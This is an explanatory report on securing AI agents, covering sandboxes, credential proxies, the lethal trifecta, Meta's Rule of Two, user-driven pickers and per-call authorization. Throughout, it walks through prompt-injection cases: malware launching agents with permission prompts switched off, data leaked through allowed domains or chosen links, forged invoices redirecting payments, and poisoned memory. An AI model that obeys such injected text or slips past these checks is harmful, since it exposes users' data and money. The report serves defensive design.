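A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system applies to a program and everything it starts. A coding agent's sandbox might allow changes only inside the project's folder, block access to the folders that contain keys, and send all network traffic through a filter that allows connections only to approved sites. If the agent runs `npm install`, the same limits apply to the package's install script.

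A sandbox has to restrict both network access and file writes. An agent with unrestricted network access can send the project's code to an outside server. If only the network is restricted, the agent can still edit `~/.zshrc` so that the code is sent when the developer next opens a terminal outside the sandbox. The sandbox also has to start with a clean set of environment variables, because file rules don't protect passwords the program already has in memory.

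Within these limits, the agent can run commands without asking the developer, and it has to ask only when a command needs something outside them. Fewer prompts should make each one easier to take seriously. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that prompts people click through may give an illusion of oversight.

The Nx attack accidentally tested this difference. The malware started Gemini with `--yolo`, which turned off its permission prompts. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches still failed because Gemini limited itself to its working folder by default. Claude's flag for skipping permissions sometimes needed approval itself, which also stopped some searches.

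Keeping the victim's GitHub token out of the sandbox would have helped more than limiting traffic to a list of approved sites. The malware used the token to upload everything through `api.github.com`, which most developers would have to allow.

A sandbox around the agent also doesn't cover anything the developer runs directly. It wouldn't have protected somebody who typed `npm install` in another window, or whose editor downloaded Nx. It also wouldn't have stopped the attack on the GitHub server, if the server ran outside the sandbox with its own token.

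Some developers run the whole agent in a container, which has its own view of the file system, or under a separate user account with an empty home directory. Both start with none of the developer's keys, so the developer has to add what the agent needs rather than find and remove everything it shouldn't have. The benefit disappears if the developer gives the container access to the real home directory to save time. A container may still reach the local network unless someone blocks that access.

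### A proxy that holds the credential

An agent that has to push code to GitHub needs some way to log in. A credential proxy lets it do so without having the token. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and the agent sends it requests with no credential or a dummy one:

```
on request from agent:
    if request.repository != task.repository: refuse
    if request.action not in [read, push]: refuse
    if request.action == push and request.branch != task.branch: refuse
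    add the real token and forward the request
```

Malware inside the sandbox can't steal the token, because the token isn't there. Without the three checks, though, the proxy would itself be a confused deputy. It would add the developer's token to any request, and an attacker could use injected text to read every private repository the developer has.

Hartman proposes a more elaborate version in a draft internet standard. One component approves or rejects requests but can't see any credentials. Another creates short-lived credentials and acts only on signed approvals. In his example, an agent that monitors servers needs access to AWS performance figures, a database, a ticket system and a chat service. It gets a token that can only read the performance figures and lasts 60 seconds, and it has to make another request to use the database.

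Hartman argues that an attacker who takes over the agent at that point can't reach the other three services, because their credentials don't exist yet. That is true of someone who steals the token, but it's less convincing for prompt injection, because the agent is still running and can request the next credential itself. Reading the database is part of its normal work, so the broker may well approve the request. Hartman would also require a person's approval for riskier actions and plant fake credentials that raise an alarm when used. These additions are sensible, but Hartman gives no test results.

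Narrower tokens are simpler, where the service offers them. They couldn't have protected Cline, because the registries gave its tokens for nightly test releases the same permissions as its tokens for production releases.

Nx got rid of its publishing tokens after the attack. npm now accepts Nx's packages only from a particular workflow in the Nx repository, so there is no permanent token to steal. But that workflow is still a deputy, and the attacker had started the publishing workflow with altered code. Under the new system, that code might have been able to publish directly, so Nx's other changes matter at least as much. The team removed the faulty workflow from every branch, and a team member now has to approve workflows that outsiders trigger.

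### What builds, tests and deployments need

All of these limits interfere with ordinary work. A build downloads packages and runs code written by strangers. Tests may need a database on the local network or a key for an outside service. Deploying a website requires a cloud profile, and releasing a package requires permission to publish. A developer who asks an agent to "fix the bug and release it" is asking for a task that needs most of the access listed in the table at the start of this section.

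Developers can give the agent substitutes for some of the access it would get from their machine. Tests can usually run against a database of invented customers, with a key that works only on a test service. A local copy of approved packages can replace access to the whole registry, although somebody has to maintain it. Developers who find this too slow will be tempted to turn the sandbox off, and the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag exists because enough people wanted to work without such restrictions.

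Deployment has to change the real system, so it has no harmless substitute. A team can leave it to a separate build service that runs after a person has approved the agent's changes. The agent then needs permission only to propose code.

But that code will later run with the build service's authority. Suppose a stranger's issue gets the agent to add a line to the build script that sends the service's environment variables to an outside address. The agent's sandbox contains no secrets and can't reach the address, so every test passes. Once a colleague approves the change, the build service runs the same line with the release credentials. The colleague therefore has to read changes to build scripts and dependency lists at least as carefully as changes to the program itself.

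## Which combinations of access should an agent not have at once?

A sandbox or a narrow token limits one kind of access. Two widely cited rules of thumb limit which kinds an agent has at the same time, because kinds of access that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has three things:

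- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Stealing data through prompt injection requires an agent with access to three things at once: untrusted content, through which the attacker influences the model; private data; and an outbound channel that carries the data to him. In the attack on GitHub's MCP server, the untrusted content was a stranger's issue, the private data was in private repositories, and the outbound channel was a public pull request.

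A single email tool can give an agent the whole combination. In Willison's example, an attacker emails a user's assistant and asks it to forward the user's password reset emails to the attacker, then delete them. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that Willison had collected, usually by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. But they can't do this for users who connect tools from several companies, so Willison tells those users to avoid the combination entirely.

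The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that can read mail and delete files but can't send anything passes the test, even though a stranger's email could get it to delete the company's accounting files. The trifecta also isn't designed to catch a payment to the invoice attacker's account, `M-9`, because he wants money rather than information.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta to cover harmful actions. Its form comes from a guideline for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. That guideline, quoted in Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), lets code combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

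Under Meta's version, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as deleting a file or moving money. A new session starts without the earlier text in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

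Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that receives a spam email telling it to send the user's inbox to an attacker. A developer could remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer could also remove C by letting the bot write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft.

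Every agent with the lethal trifecta also has all three of Meta's properties, since each part of the trifecta falls under one of them. The reverse isn't true, because an agent can change state without being able to send data to an attacker. Meta's rule therefore applies to more agents, but it allows them to run with supervision.

### Four versions of the invoice assistant

Suppose the company that buys paper from Northgate is choosing between four versions of its assistant. The read-only version shows its answers to the owner as plain text. The payment version reads incoming invoices and can pay suppliers whose accounts the owner has saved, but it can't add a message to a payment. The browsing version uses a browser with no logins and has no access to company documents.

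| Version | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mail | Passes: no way to send data out | Passes: A and B |
| Mail with sending | Fails: has all three | Needs supervision: A, B and C |
| Payments to saved payees only | Passes: no way to send data to a stranger | Needs supervision: A, B and C |
| Web browsing with no accounts | Passes: no private data | Passes: A and C |

The rules differ on payments to saved payees. An attacker who isn't on the list can't get data or money, but the assistant still reads outsiders' invoices and moves the company's money. Supervision makes sense here because a saved payee like Northgate could inflate its invoice if it were dishonest.

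Meta's own example makes this row less certain. If limiting Email-Bot to trusted recipients removes C, then limiting payments to saved payees arguably removes it too, and the rule would allow the assistant to pay the inflated invoice unsupervised. However, the rule's wording suggests that C still applies, since a payment changes state whoever receives it.

Meta and Willison both consider it dangerous for an agent to be able to read mail and also send messages. Meta would allow the combination if the owner approves each message, while Willison's advice to users makes no such exception.

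### Dangerous pairs

When the Rule of Two came out, Willison (2025) praised it in *New prompt injection papers* for covering more than data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. He wrote that making an exception for that pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

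Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore make only changes that don't matter to its user's security, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

The reply makes the rule consistent, but the difficult judgement is now deciding what counts as B. A shared folder of draft invoices may not look sensitive until somebody makes a payment based on one. To classify the folder, the developer has to work out what harm a change could cause, which a simple rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

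Ayzenberg's answer also considers only the agent's own user. One of Meta's examples with A and C is a research assistant that fills in forms and sends requests to any web address. A malicious page could get it to post spam on other people's sites. Meta says the rule doesn't address this threat.

The read-only mail assistant has a different permitted pair, A and B. A stranger's email could still get the assistant to mislead the owner into paying `M-9` herself. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, but here it would cost the company £4,800.

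With B and C, safety depends on who counts as trusted. If the assistant reads mail only from known suppliers, an attacker who takes over Northgate's mailbox can send messages that the assistant will trust.

### Outbound channels that are easy to miss

The table assumes that somebody can tell whether an agent has a way to send data out. That is hard to establish, since loading an image or showing the user a link to click may be enough. Companies have tried to limit agents to approved destinations, and Willison has collected cases in which attackers could use what remained:

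- Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, could by default connect only to listed domains. In January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor showed that one of them, Anthropic's own API, was enough. The injected text included the attacker's API key, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, which sounds harmless. But opening such an email could load images from outside sites, and in May 2026 researchers showed that those requests could leak download links for the user's files.
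- Claude's web tool could open addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul described a site that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to spell out the user's name by following them. The tool's rules allowed every link, and the choice of links revealed the name. He also got the user's home city and employer.

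Anthropic fixed the last vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. In all three cases, the software restricted where the agent could connect but not what a permitted connection could carry.

The payment assistant could have the same problem. If the bank lets it write a payment reference, it could put private data there for a dishonest supplier to read. Even without a reference, the pence in each amount can carry two digits, which is too slow for stealing an inbox but enough for a four-digit code.

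### When a session leaves something behind

Meta's limit applies to one session, but many assistants keep notes between sessions. Suppose an assistant browses the web on Monday without access to any accounts, and a malicious page gets it to write down that Northgate's new account is `M-9`. On Tuesday, in a new session, the assistant has access to the bank but sees no outside material except its own notes. Monday's session had A and C and Tuesday's has B and C, so both satisfy the rule if the notes count as trusted. If the bank tool accepts any account number, the assistant can still pay the attacker.

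The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that injected text can stay in an agent's memory and affect its decisions long after the source is gone. A company could treat a note as untrusted if the session that wrote it had read untrusted content. Tuesday's session would then have all three properties. After a few weeks, though, most of the assistant's memory might be untrusted, unless the software tracked where each note came from instead of banning whole combinations.

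Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session. An agent might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently give up external communication before it opens the company's internal systems. The change must be permanent because the web text remains in the model's context alongside the private data.

Cutting off communication stops data theft, but if the agent can still edit internal systems, text from the web can influence those edits. Under a strict reading of C, the agent would also lose write access, though Meta's example mentions only communication.

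### Assistants that need all three

An assistant that pays invoices in a single session needs all three properties, because it has to read documents from outside the company, use the company's bank account and move money. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses are hard to fit into the rule, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

People have adopted such assistants anyway. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an AI agent used as a personal assistant, as having all three parts of the trifecta. It reports that OpenClaw reached hundreds of thousands of active deployments within weeks in late 2025.

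For these agents, the Rule of Two relies on human supervision, and there is evidence that people supervise badly. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, which decides on actions without asking the user each time, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

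Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and a paid tester may care less about a test machine than an owner does about her bank account. Still, the result makes it hard to count a click on "approve" as removing a property. A fraudulent invoice would also be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, because it looks like an ordinary bill.

Another approach is to split the task so that no single model has everything. *L3M* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents, describes an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. It never reads the reports itself:

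1. An ordinary program gives the report to a second model that has no files, no network access and no other permissions.
2. The program asks that model whether the report describes a particular kind of fault.
3. It accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear".
4. The agent receives that one word.

A malicious report can still produce the wrong word, but it can't pass instructions to the agent. The same design could help the invoice assistant identify which saved supplier sent a bill. It works less well for the amount, because no short list contains every possible amount and the second model would have to pass on a number that an attacker may have written.

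### Why use such a coarse rule?

The main argument for both rules is that a developer can apply them by examining the agent's tools and data before it runs, without predicting what an attacker will write or how persuasive it will be. Meta suggests that each tool could carry a label listing the properties it involves, so that software could allow a call, block it or ask for approval. The hidden outbound channels show that such labels could be wrong, but a person can inspect a list of tools more easily than a model's behaviour.

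Researchers tested defences that try to detect or resist injected instructions, and most failed once the attackers could adapt to them. Willison took that finding as a strong case for the Rule of Two.

Model-level defences have done better in newer tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The attempts came from 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen beforehand. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%.

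Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he didn't think auto mode could stop. In this attack, a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second program, which steals the data. The test is a good reason to prefer these models to weaker ones, but it doesn't justify giving them all three kinds of access when a task needs only two.

### Adoption, and how many agents break the rules

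OpenAI has built settings that remove parts of the trifecta. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, announced in October 2025, which lets the agent act without the user's credentials. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests from ChatGPT. OpenAI says injected instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers in this mode. Lockdown Mode is optional, and the company's security chief recommends it for people at elevated risk. Willison approves of the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly prevent data theft.

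OpenClaw also leaves the choice to the user. It can run tool calls in containers, but Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users have to turn this on.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 guidance on agent security includes the trifecta. It describes a ban on having all three parts at once as "one proposed mitigation" that may help in higher-risk uses, and tells companies to weigh the ban against usability. This is much weaker than Meta's statement that agents *must* have no more than two properties.

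Nobody seems to have measured how many deployed agents break either rule. The closest studies count the components that people can add to agents. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for any that could bring in outside content, read private data or send data out. It found at least one such tool on 27.2% of the servers, but only two servers offered all three abilities. An agent is therefore more likely to acquire all three when its user connects several servers. The paper tested this with ten sets of tools, and its attack worked with nine.

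*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied skills from ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes code. It examined every possible pair of 651 skills that had each passed the paper's safety check alone, or 211,575 pairs. An automated scan flagged 6,996 pairs in which the two skills together could read files, access credentials and send data out. The scan did not check for exposure to untrusted content.

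Wang and colleagues reviewed 20 of the flagged pairs by hand and found that only five were real risks. That suggests about 1,750 risky pairs, or 0.8% of the total, though with such a small sample the number could plausibly be from 600 to 3,400. The study doesn't measure how many people have installed both skills in any of these pairs. It also leaves out 869 skills that failed the check on their own, some of which may be able to read private data and send it out without a second skill.

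## Can a user's selection be the grant of permission?

A developer who follows the Rule of Two has to decide what an agent can access before knowing which file or contact a task will involve. The user often does know, and tells the program by choosing it, for example in the dialog that appears after clicking "Open". A powerbox is a trusted component that treats this choice as permission and gives the program access to only the item the user picks.

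### What happens when the user picks a file

Suppose a word processor runs in a sandbox with no access to the user's files, and the user wants to edit `contract.txt`.

1. The word processor asks the powerbox for a file to edit. It doesn't name one.
2. The powerbox, a separate program with the user's rights, opens its own window and lists the user's files.
3. The user clicks `contract.txt`.
4. The powerbox opens the file and sends the word processor a reference to it, such as a file descriptor.
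5. The word processor reads and writes the file through that reference.

The word processor has no access to the list and can't open the file listed next to `contract.txt`. If the user closes the window without choosing, the word processor receives no file. An ordinary file dialog looks the same on screen, but the program using it can already open all of the user's files, and the dialog gives it only a name. At Tymshare, a powerbox running with the customer's rights could not have given the compiler a reference to BILL.

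The user has to trust the powerbox, which can open every file, and the operating system. The system must block every other route to the files, and it must stop the word processor from covering the powerbox's window or faking clicks in it. Even a convincing imitation of the window would give the word processor no access, because clicks there go only to the word processor. The user also has to trust the word processor with `contract.txt`, because it can send the file anywhere if it has network access.

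### From CapDesk to the Mac

CapDesk, an experimental desktop, gave its programs files in this way. It was based on E, a programming language built around capabilities, so it didn't show whether ordinary software could work this way. Polaris, from HP Labs, tried the idea on Windows XP. Users configured existing applications to start with only the rights each one needed, and a powerbox then gave them access to individual files. In *Polaris*, Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006) claim that this protected so well against viruses that security dialogs became unnecessary.

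Some existing software was harder than others to adapt to Plash, a similar project for Linux. For the text editor Emacs, Plash's developer only had to replace the function that asks for a file name, according to *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, a mailing-list post. Gtk, a toolkit many Linux programs use for windows and buttons, was harder because those programs were written to treat the file dialog as one of their own windows, which they could inspect and alter. *Announce*, the post that introduced Plash's version for Gtk, explains that most of those operations did nothing once the dialog belonged to a separate program.

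Apple brought the idea to ordinary users through the Mac's Open dialog. According to Mothers Ruin, a software developer's site, a system service outside the app's sandbox controls the dialog. When the user picks a file, macOS extends the app's sandbox to include it. The developer declares beforehand whether the app needs to change such files or only read them, and the app can save a "bookmark" to keep its access after a restart.

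Users didn't have to learn anything new, but some developers struggled. *Accessing linked files when sandboxed*, a question on Apple's developer forum, concerns documents that refer to images stored elsewhere. Picking the document doesn't grant access to the images, so the user has to pick those too. Another developer warned that a program with many old documents could have to ask the user "possibly thousands of times". McBride (2012) called this ridiculous in *Suggestions for handling old document files with file paths in a sandbox* and gave his app access to the whole file system.

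Selection can also grant too much. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains that if the user picks a folder, the app can generally reach everything inside it, including nested folders. One sandboxed file manager asks its users at launch to select their home folder or even `/`, the top of the file system. The request is reasonable for a file manager, but a single selection then removes most of the sandbox's protection.

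Sandstorm, a platform for web applications, extended the powerbox beyond files. It runs each document, calendar or other item in an isolated container called a grain. An app that needs to add an event requests "a calendar", because it can't see which calendars the user has. Sandstorm shows the ones that fit, and the user chooses. The app's page receives a token that works only in the user's current session, and the app's server exchanges it for a lasting one. The user can later find the connection and cancel it. It also ends automatically if the person who made it loses a permission that the app requires.

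A selection can have wider effects than the user expects. In a Sandstorm app that keeps collections of grains, a single click on "Add grain" can give all of the user's collaborators access to it, which Sandstorm (2016) presents as an advantage. Somebody who thinks of a collection as a private list of bookmarks could share a document by accident.

### How much of what apps need could selection cover?

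*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to cameras, location and other resources. In this design, an app's camera button belongs to the operating system. Clicking the button takes a photo and gives it to the app, without letting the app use the camera later. To prevent clickjacking, the system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds.

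To find out how many apps could work this way, they took the 50 most popular paid and 50 most popular free Android apps of November 2011. They went through each app's menus looking for features that used the resources it had requested, and found 143 uses:

| How the app used the resource | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In direct response to the user's action | 89 | 62% |
| On a schedule, such as a regular backup | 11 | 8% |
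| In ways that needed permanent access | 12 | 8% |
| For something unrelated to its main purpose, such as advertising | 11 | 8% |
| Unknown | 20 | 14% |

They conclude that a higher number, 95 of the 100 apps, could do their intended job without permanent access if a few let the user set a schedule or displayed content without reading it. This figure seems to leave out the 31 uses in the last two rows. It is also an estimate of what redesigned apps could do, since none of these apps had the special buttons.

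Roesner and colleagues also surveyed 186 people, using screenshots from real apps. Most thought an app couldn't use the camera or send a text message before they pressed the relevant button, and that it shouldn't be able to. They were less strict about location. In an earlier survey of 139 people, over 40% believed, wrongly, that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted. Participants in both surveys were mostly men, but the answers suggest that many people already think of pressing a button as giving permission.

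The 62% figure is a poor guide to agents, though. People operated the apps of 2011 by hand, so most of what the apps did followed a click, whereas people use agents partly to avoid those clicks.

### Giving an agent one item

Agents often get access to far more than one item. *AC4A* (2026) points out that a user who wants an agent to create a calendar event must grant access to the whole calendar, including permission to read and change other events. A picker could instead give the agent access to one calendar, an attached document or a chosen repository.

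The email tool `reply` couldn't start a conversation, for example with a plumber the user had never written to. If the plumber is in the user's address book, a picker solves this:

```
agent:    pick("contact")
picker:   shows the address book; the user clicks the plumber
picker:   handles["c1"] = {address: <the plumber's>, messages_left: 1}
agent:    send("c1", text)
```

A stranger's text could cause the agent to call `pick`, but it couldn't make the selection. The user would see an address book appear for no obvious reason and could close it.

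Picking an item doesn't establish what the agent may do with it. A user who attaches a contract to ask about a clause may not want the agent to edit it. The handles in Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO also record the operation, its permitted side effects, the task and the stage of the work. A click can supply the file, but the software has to get the other details from elsewhere.

*AgentBound* (2025) divides this work between the developer and the user. Each MCP server comes with a list of the general kinds of access it needs, such as reading files, and the user specifies which files, folders or web addresses these cover when the agent first runs. For an agent that documents a project, the user lets it read the code folder, write to the README file and look for more documentation at a given web address. If the agent asks for something outside the list, such as environment variables, the software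 blocks the request. But if the folder changes on every run, the user has to consent every time.

The closest descendant of Sandstorm comes from its founder, Kenton Varda, who now works at Cloudflare. *Gadgets* (Varda, 2026) presents a system in which each item the user makes, such as a slide deck, is a "gadget" with its own code, data and sandbox. An agent can rewrite the code, but the platform controls who may open the gadget. Cloudflare has since released the system as Cloudflare OS.

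Agents and gadgets reach outside services through connectors called Gatekeepers. The user attaches particular resources, and the agent can read only those. *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025) describes the underlying mechanism, in which the program that starts a sandbox gives it an object, `env`, containing references to services. Requests made through these references normally go back to that program, which supervises them and can forward them. Before a user shares a gadget, the platform checks that the recipient also has permission to use everything connected to it, which avoids the accident that Sandstorm's collections allow.

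Attaching two items also gives the agent a way to carry data between them. A user might have good reasons to attach both a customer database and a chat channel, without wanting customer records in the chat. Cloudflare addresses this by letting a Gatekeeper mark data as so sensitive that an agent can't write anywhere else after reading it. A security bug in a gadget's code can still lead to misuse of whatever the user has attached, so Varda goes too far in claiming that such bugs don't matter. The protection also depends on the sandbox, and Cloudflare warns people who run the software themselves that its runtime needs further isolation.

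### Choosing and approving

In Sandstorm, the user chooses which calendar an app should use. The user would have to make that choice even if nobody cared about security, because the app needs a calendar to add an event to. An approval prompt interrupts the user after the program has already chosen a calendar, and the work continues only if the user clicks "yes." People get used to clicking it, as Anthropic's testers may have when most of them approved a dangerous command.

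A picker becomes an approval prompt if it shows only one item or the agent has already ticked the boxes, because the user then only has to click "yes".

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June. Four relied at least partly on frequent permission prompts. The usual alternative was to have a language model review the agent's actions, and users had little control over this review. The Claude chatbot, for instance, created an email draft without asking, although it was set to "Needs approval". The fifth agent, ChatGPT's agent mode, had no permission settings for its remote browser and freely opened Gmail.

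Writing rules in advance may not help either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the users wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. The comparison didn't include a picker, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

### When there is nothing to pick yet

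Suppose the company owner tells her assistant, "Deal with my unpaid invoices." She hasn't picked any because she doesn't know which ones are unpaid. Finding out is part of the assistant's job, so the search has to come before any selection.

The user could select her whole mailbox, which is much like selecting `/`, the root folder, on a Mac. The assistant would then read every email from a stranger along with the invoices.

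The search could also happen inside the picker. Roesner and colleagues built a version in which the user types a query, the picker collects results from several apps, and the requesting app receives only the result the user picks. An agent could suggest the query without seeing the results. This would work for "find my lease", but an ordinary search can't tell whether somebody has paid an invoice, because that requires comparing the email with the bank statement.

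The company could separate reading from paying. One assistant reads the mail and the bank records but can't pay or send anything. It lists the invoices, the owner ticks the ones she wants to pay, and each tick creates a handle for one payment. This limits what the assistant can do with her money, although it still reads all her mail. She can check each line when there are six invoices, but with two hundred she will probably click "select all", which amounts to an approval prompt again.

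### A list somebody else wrote

The assistant that prepares this list has also read the attacker's invoice, so a line reading "Northgate, £4,800" could lead to a payment to `M-9`. The owner's click would be genuine and the handle would cover only one payment, but the money would go to the attacker. The picker can prevent this by taking the account number from the company's saved suppliers. The assistant would then supply only the supplier's name and the amount, though the amount could still be wrong.

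Even an accurate file picker shows file names that other people chose. An attacker can email a document called `Northgate-contract-final.pdf`, and an agent under the attacker's influence can tell the user to pick it.

Roesner and colleagues tested how well a trustworthy label protects people from a misleading one. They gave participants copy and paste buttons whose text an app controlled. When the cursor passed over a button, the system displayed the button's true function next to the cursor. Most participants (61%) said they hadn't noticed the cursor text, and the attacks succeeded in 87% of trials. The researchers concluded that the system must control the whole button. In an agent's chat window, the model writes most of what the user reads, so a correct detail in the picker may not be enough to counter bad advice in the chat.

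A malicious app can also give people another reason to click a permission button. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which the noughts are buttons that reveal the player's location. They accept that such tricks may be easier with their design than with intrusive prompts, but note that prompts can be abused in the same way.

### When nobody is at the screen

A powerbox needs a user to make the choice. Mac developers ran into this problem with command-line tools, which can't show an Open dialog. *Sandboxing a Command Line Tool With Paths As Arguments* describes one workaround, in which an ordinary app asks the user beforehand and passes the saved permission to the tool.

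An agent that works overnight can start with items the user picked in the evening. These are enough for it to check a known supplier's deliveries every hour. But if the supplier writes at two in the morning that another firm has taken over the delivery, the agent has no handle for that firm and has to wait for the user to select it.

Cloudflare OS reduces the time an agent spends waiting for approval by simulating the result of an action that needs it. The agent continues as if the action had happened, and the user reviews the queued actions later. This works for sending an email, but a simulation can't supply the contents of a document the agent isn't allowed to read. The user also still has to approve the queued actions, so the queue has the same weaknesses as any other approval prompt.

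A user's selection can also remain in force after the session in which it was made. Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Claude Cowork doesn't carry folder access over to a new session, but they found no way within the app to revoke it from an old one. A user who reopens a month-old conversation gives the agent access to its folder again, perhaps without remembering what the folder contains.

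## How can an agent's request carry only the authority it needs?

When no user is there to pick an item, software must decide whether each tool call may go ahead. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by the people and programs behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope, the session, and evidence of where its contents came from. Current designs check different parts of this description. Per-call authorization compares the arguments with the operator's rules. Capability tokens limit which actions the agent can request, and for how long. Provenance tracking traces the arguments to their sources.

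The fraudulent invoice, which gives the attacker's account `M-9` instead of Northgate's `N-1`, shows how these designs differ.

### What common frameworks check

Developers often build agents on a framework, which handles the exchange between the model and its tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the argument values in a call are authorised before the call runs.

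Mellafe Zuvic calls the limit on tools "capability gating", where "capability" means a tool the agent can call rather than an unforgeable reference.

LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. `M-9` passes this check because it is a well-formed account number. A developer can attach functions that run whenever the agent uses a tool, but their return values don't reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and uses keys with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model chose.

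To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated payment system through a tool that changes where a merchant's payouts go. When a fixed model output contained a request to switch the payouts to an attacker's account, LangChain made the change.

The audit covers particular versions of the public code and leaves out Stripe's remote server. It also doesn't report a vulnerability in the frameworks. The company has to specify which accounts it pays, because a framework can't determine this on its own. But a framework could block a payment tool from running until somebody has supplied that information, and none of these three frameworks does so.

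### Checking each call with ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate adds the missing check. It sits between the model and the tools, and no model takes part in its decisions. The company might give it this policy:

```
pay:
    account:          one of [N-1]
    amount:           0 to 5000
    idempotency key:  required
```

ScopeGate then goes through five stages:

1. It refuses any tool that isn't in the policy.
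2. It refuses the call if a restricted argument has a value that isn't on its list.
3. For payments and refunds, it requires the amount to be a real number within the range.
4. For tools that need one, it requires an idempotency key, which lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key has to come from trusted software, not from the model.
5. It allows the call only if every check succeeds, and treats any error as a refusal.

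The payment to `M-9` fails at the second stage, however persuasive the invoice is. If Northgate itself dishonestly bills £48,000 instead of £4,800, the payment fails at the third stage. That stage would still allow an inflated bill for £4,900, and it would block a genuine one for £6,000. ScopeGate's published procedure checks only that a key is present, so the bank still has to recognise a repeated payment.

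Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 calls designed to get past it, for example by adding invisible characters to an account number or misspelling a tool's name. ScopeGate allowed none of them. The tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which accepted an amount of NaN, the value computers use for "not a number". Any comparison with NaN comes out false, including the check for whether the amount was above the ceiling, so the prototype let it through.

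In another test, a model acting as the attacker had 40 attempts and saw the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless.

These are small tests by ScopeGate's own developer, Mellafe Zuvic, who doesn't present them as proof that nobody can bypass it. When a list allows only one account, an attacker can get another past it only by finding a bug, so the tests mainly check the code. They show much less about how often ScopeGate would block real work, because the main test of legitimate calls had only ten, all of which it allowed.

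Lists also suit some arguments better than others. A company can list its suppliers' accounts but not every acceptable sentence in an email.

### A shared test

Researchers often compare defences that cover more than payments using a benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, and puts an attacker's instructions in some of the emails, files and other material the agent reads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a program then checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the result.

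The original benchmark had 629 attack cases, and version 1.2.2 has 949. Researchers report the attack success rate together with the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing.

### Capability tokens in AgentCap

AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, issues a signed token for each approved request. The token records:

- the agent and the session it belongs to;
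- the action and the resource;
- the purpose the agent declared;
- the time it expires and the number of calls it allows;
- the agent's trust score, any permissions it needed first, and any it mustn't hold at the same time;
- a link to the record of the decision.

A gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining calls before it forwards the request to the tool. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match those the token allows.

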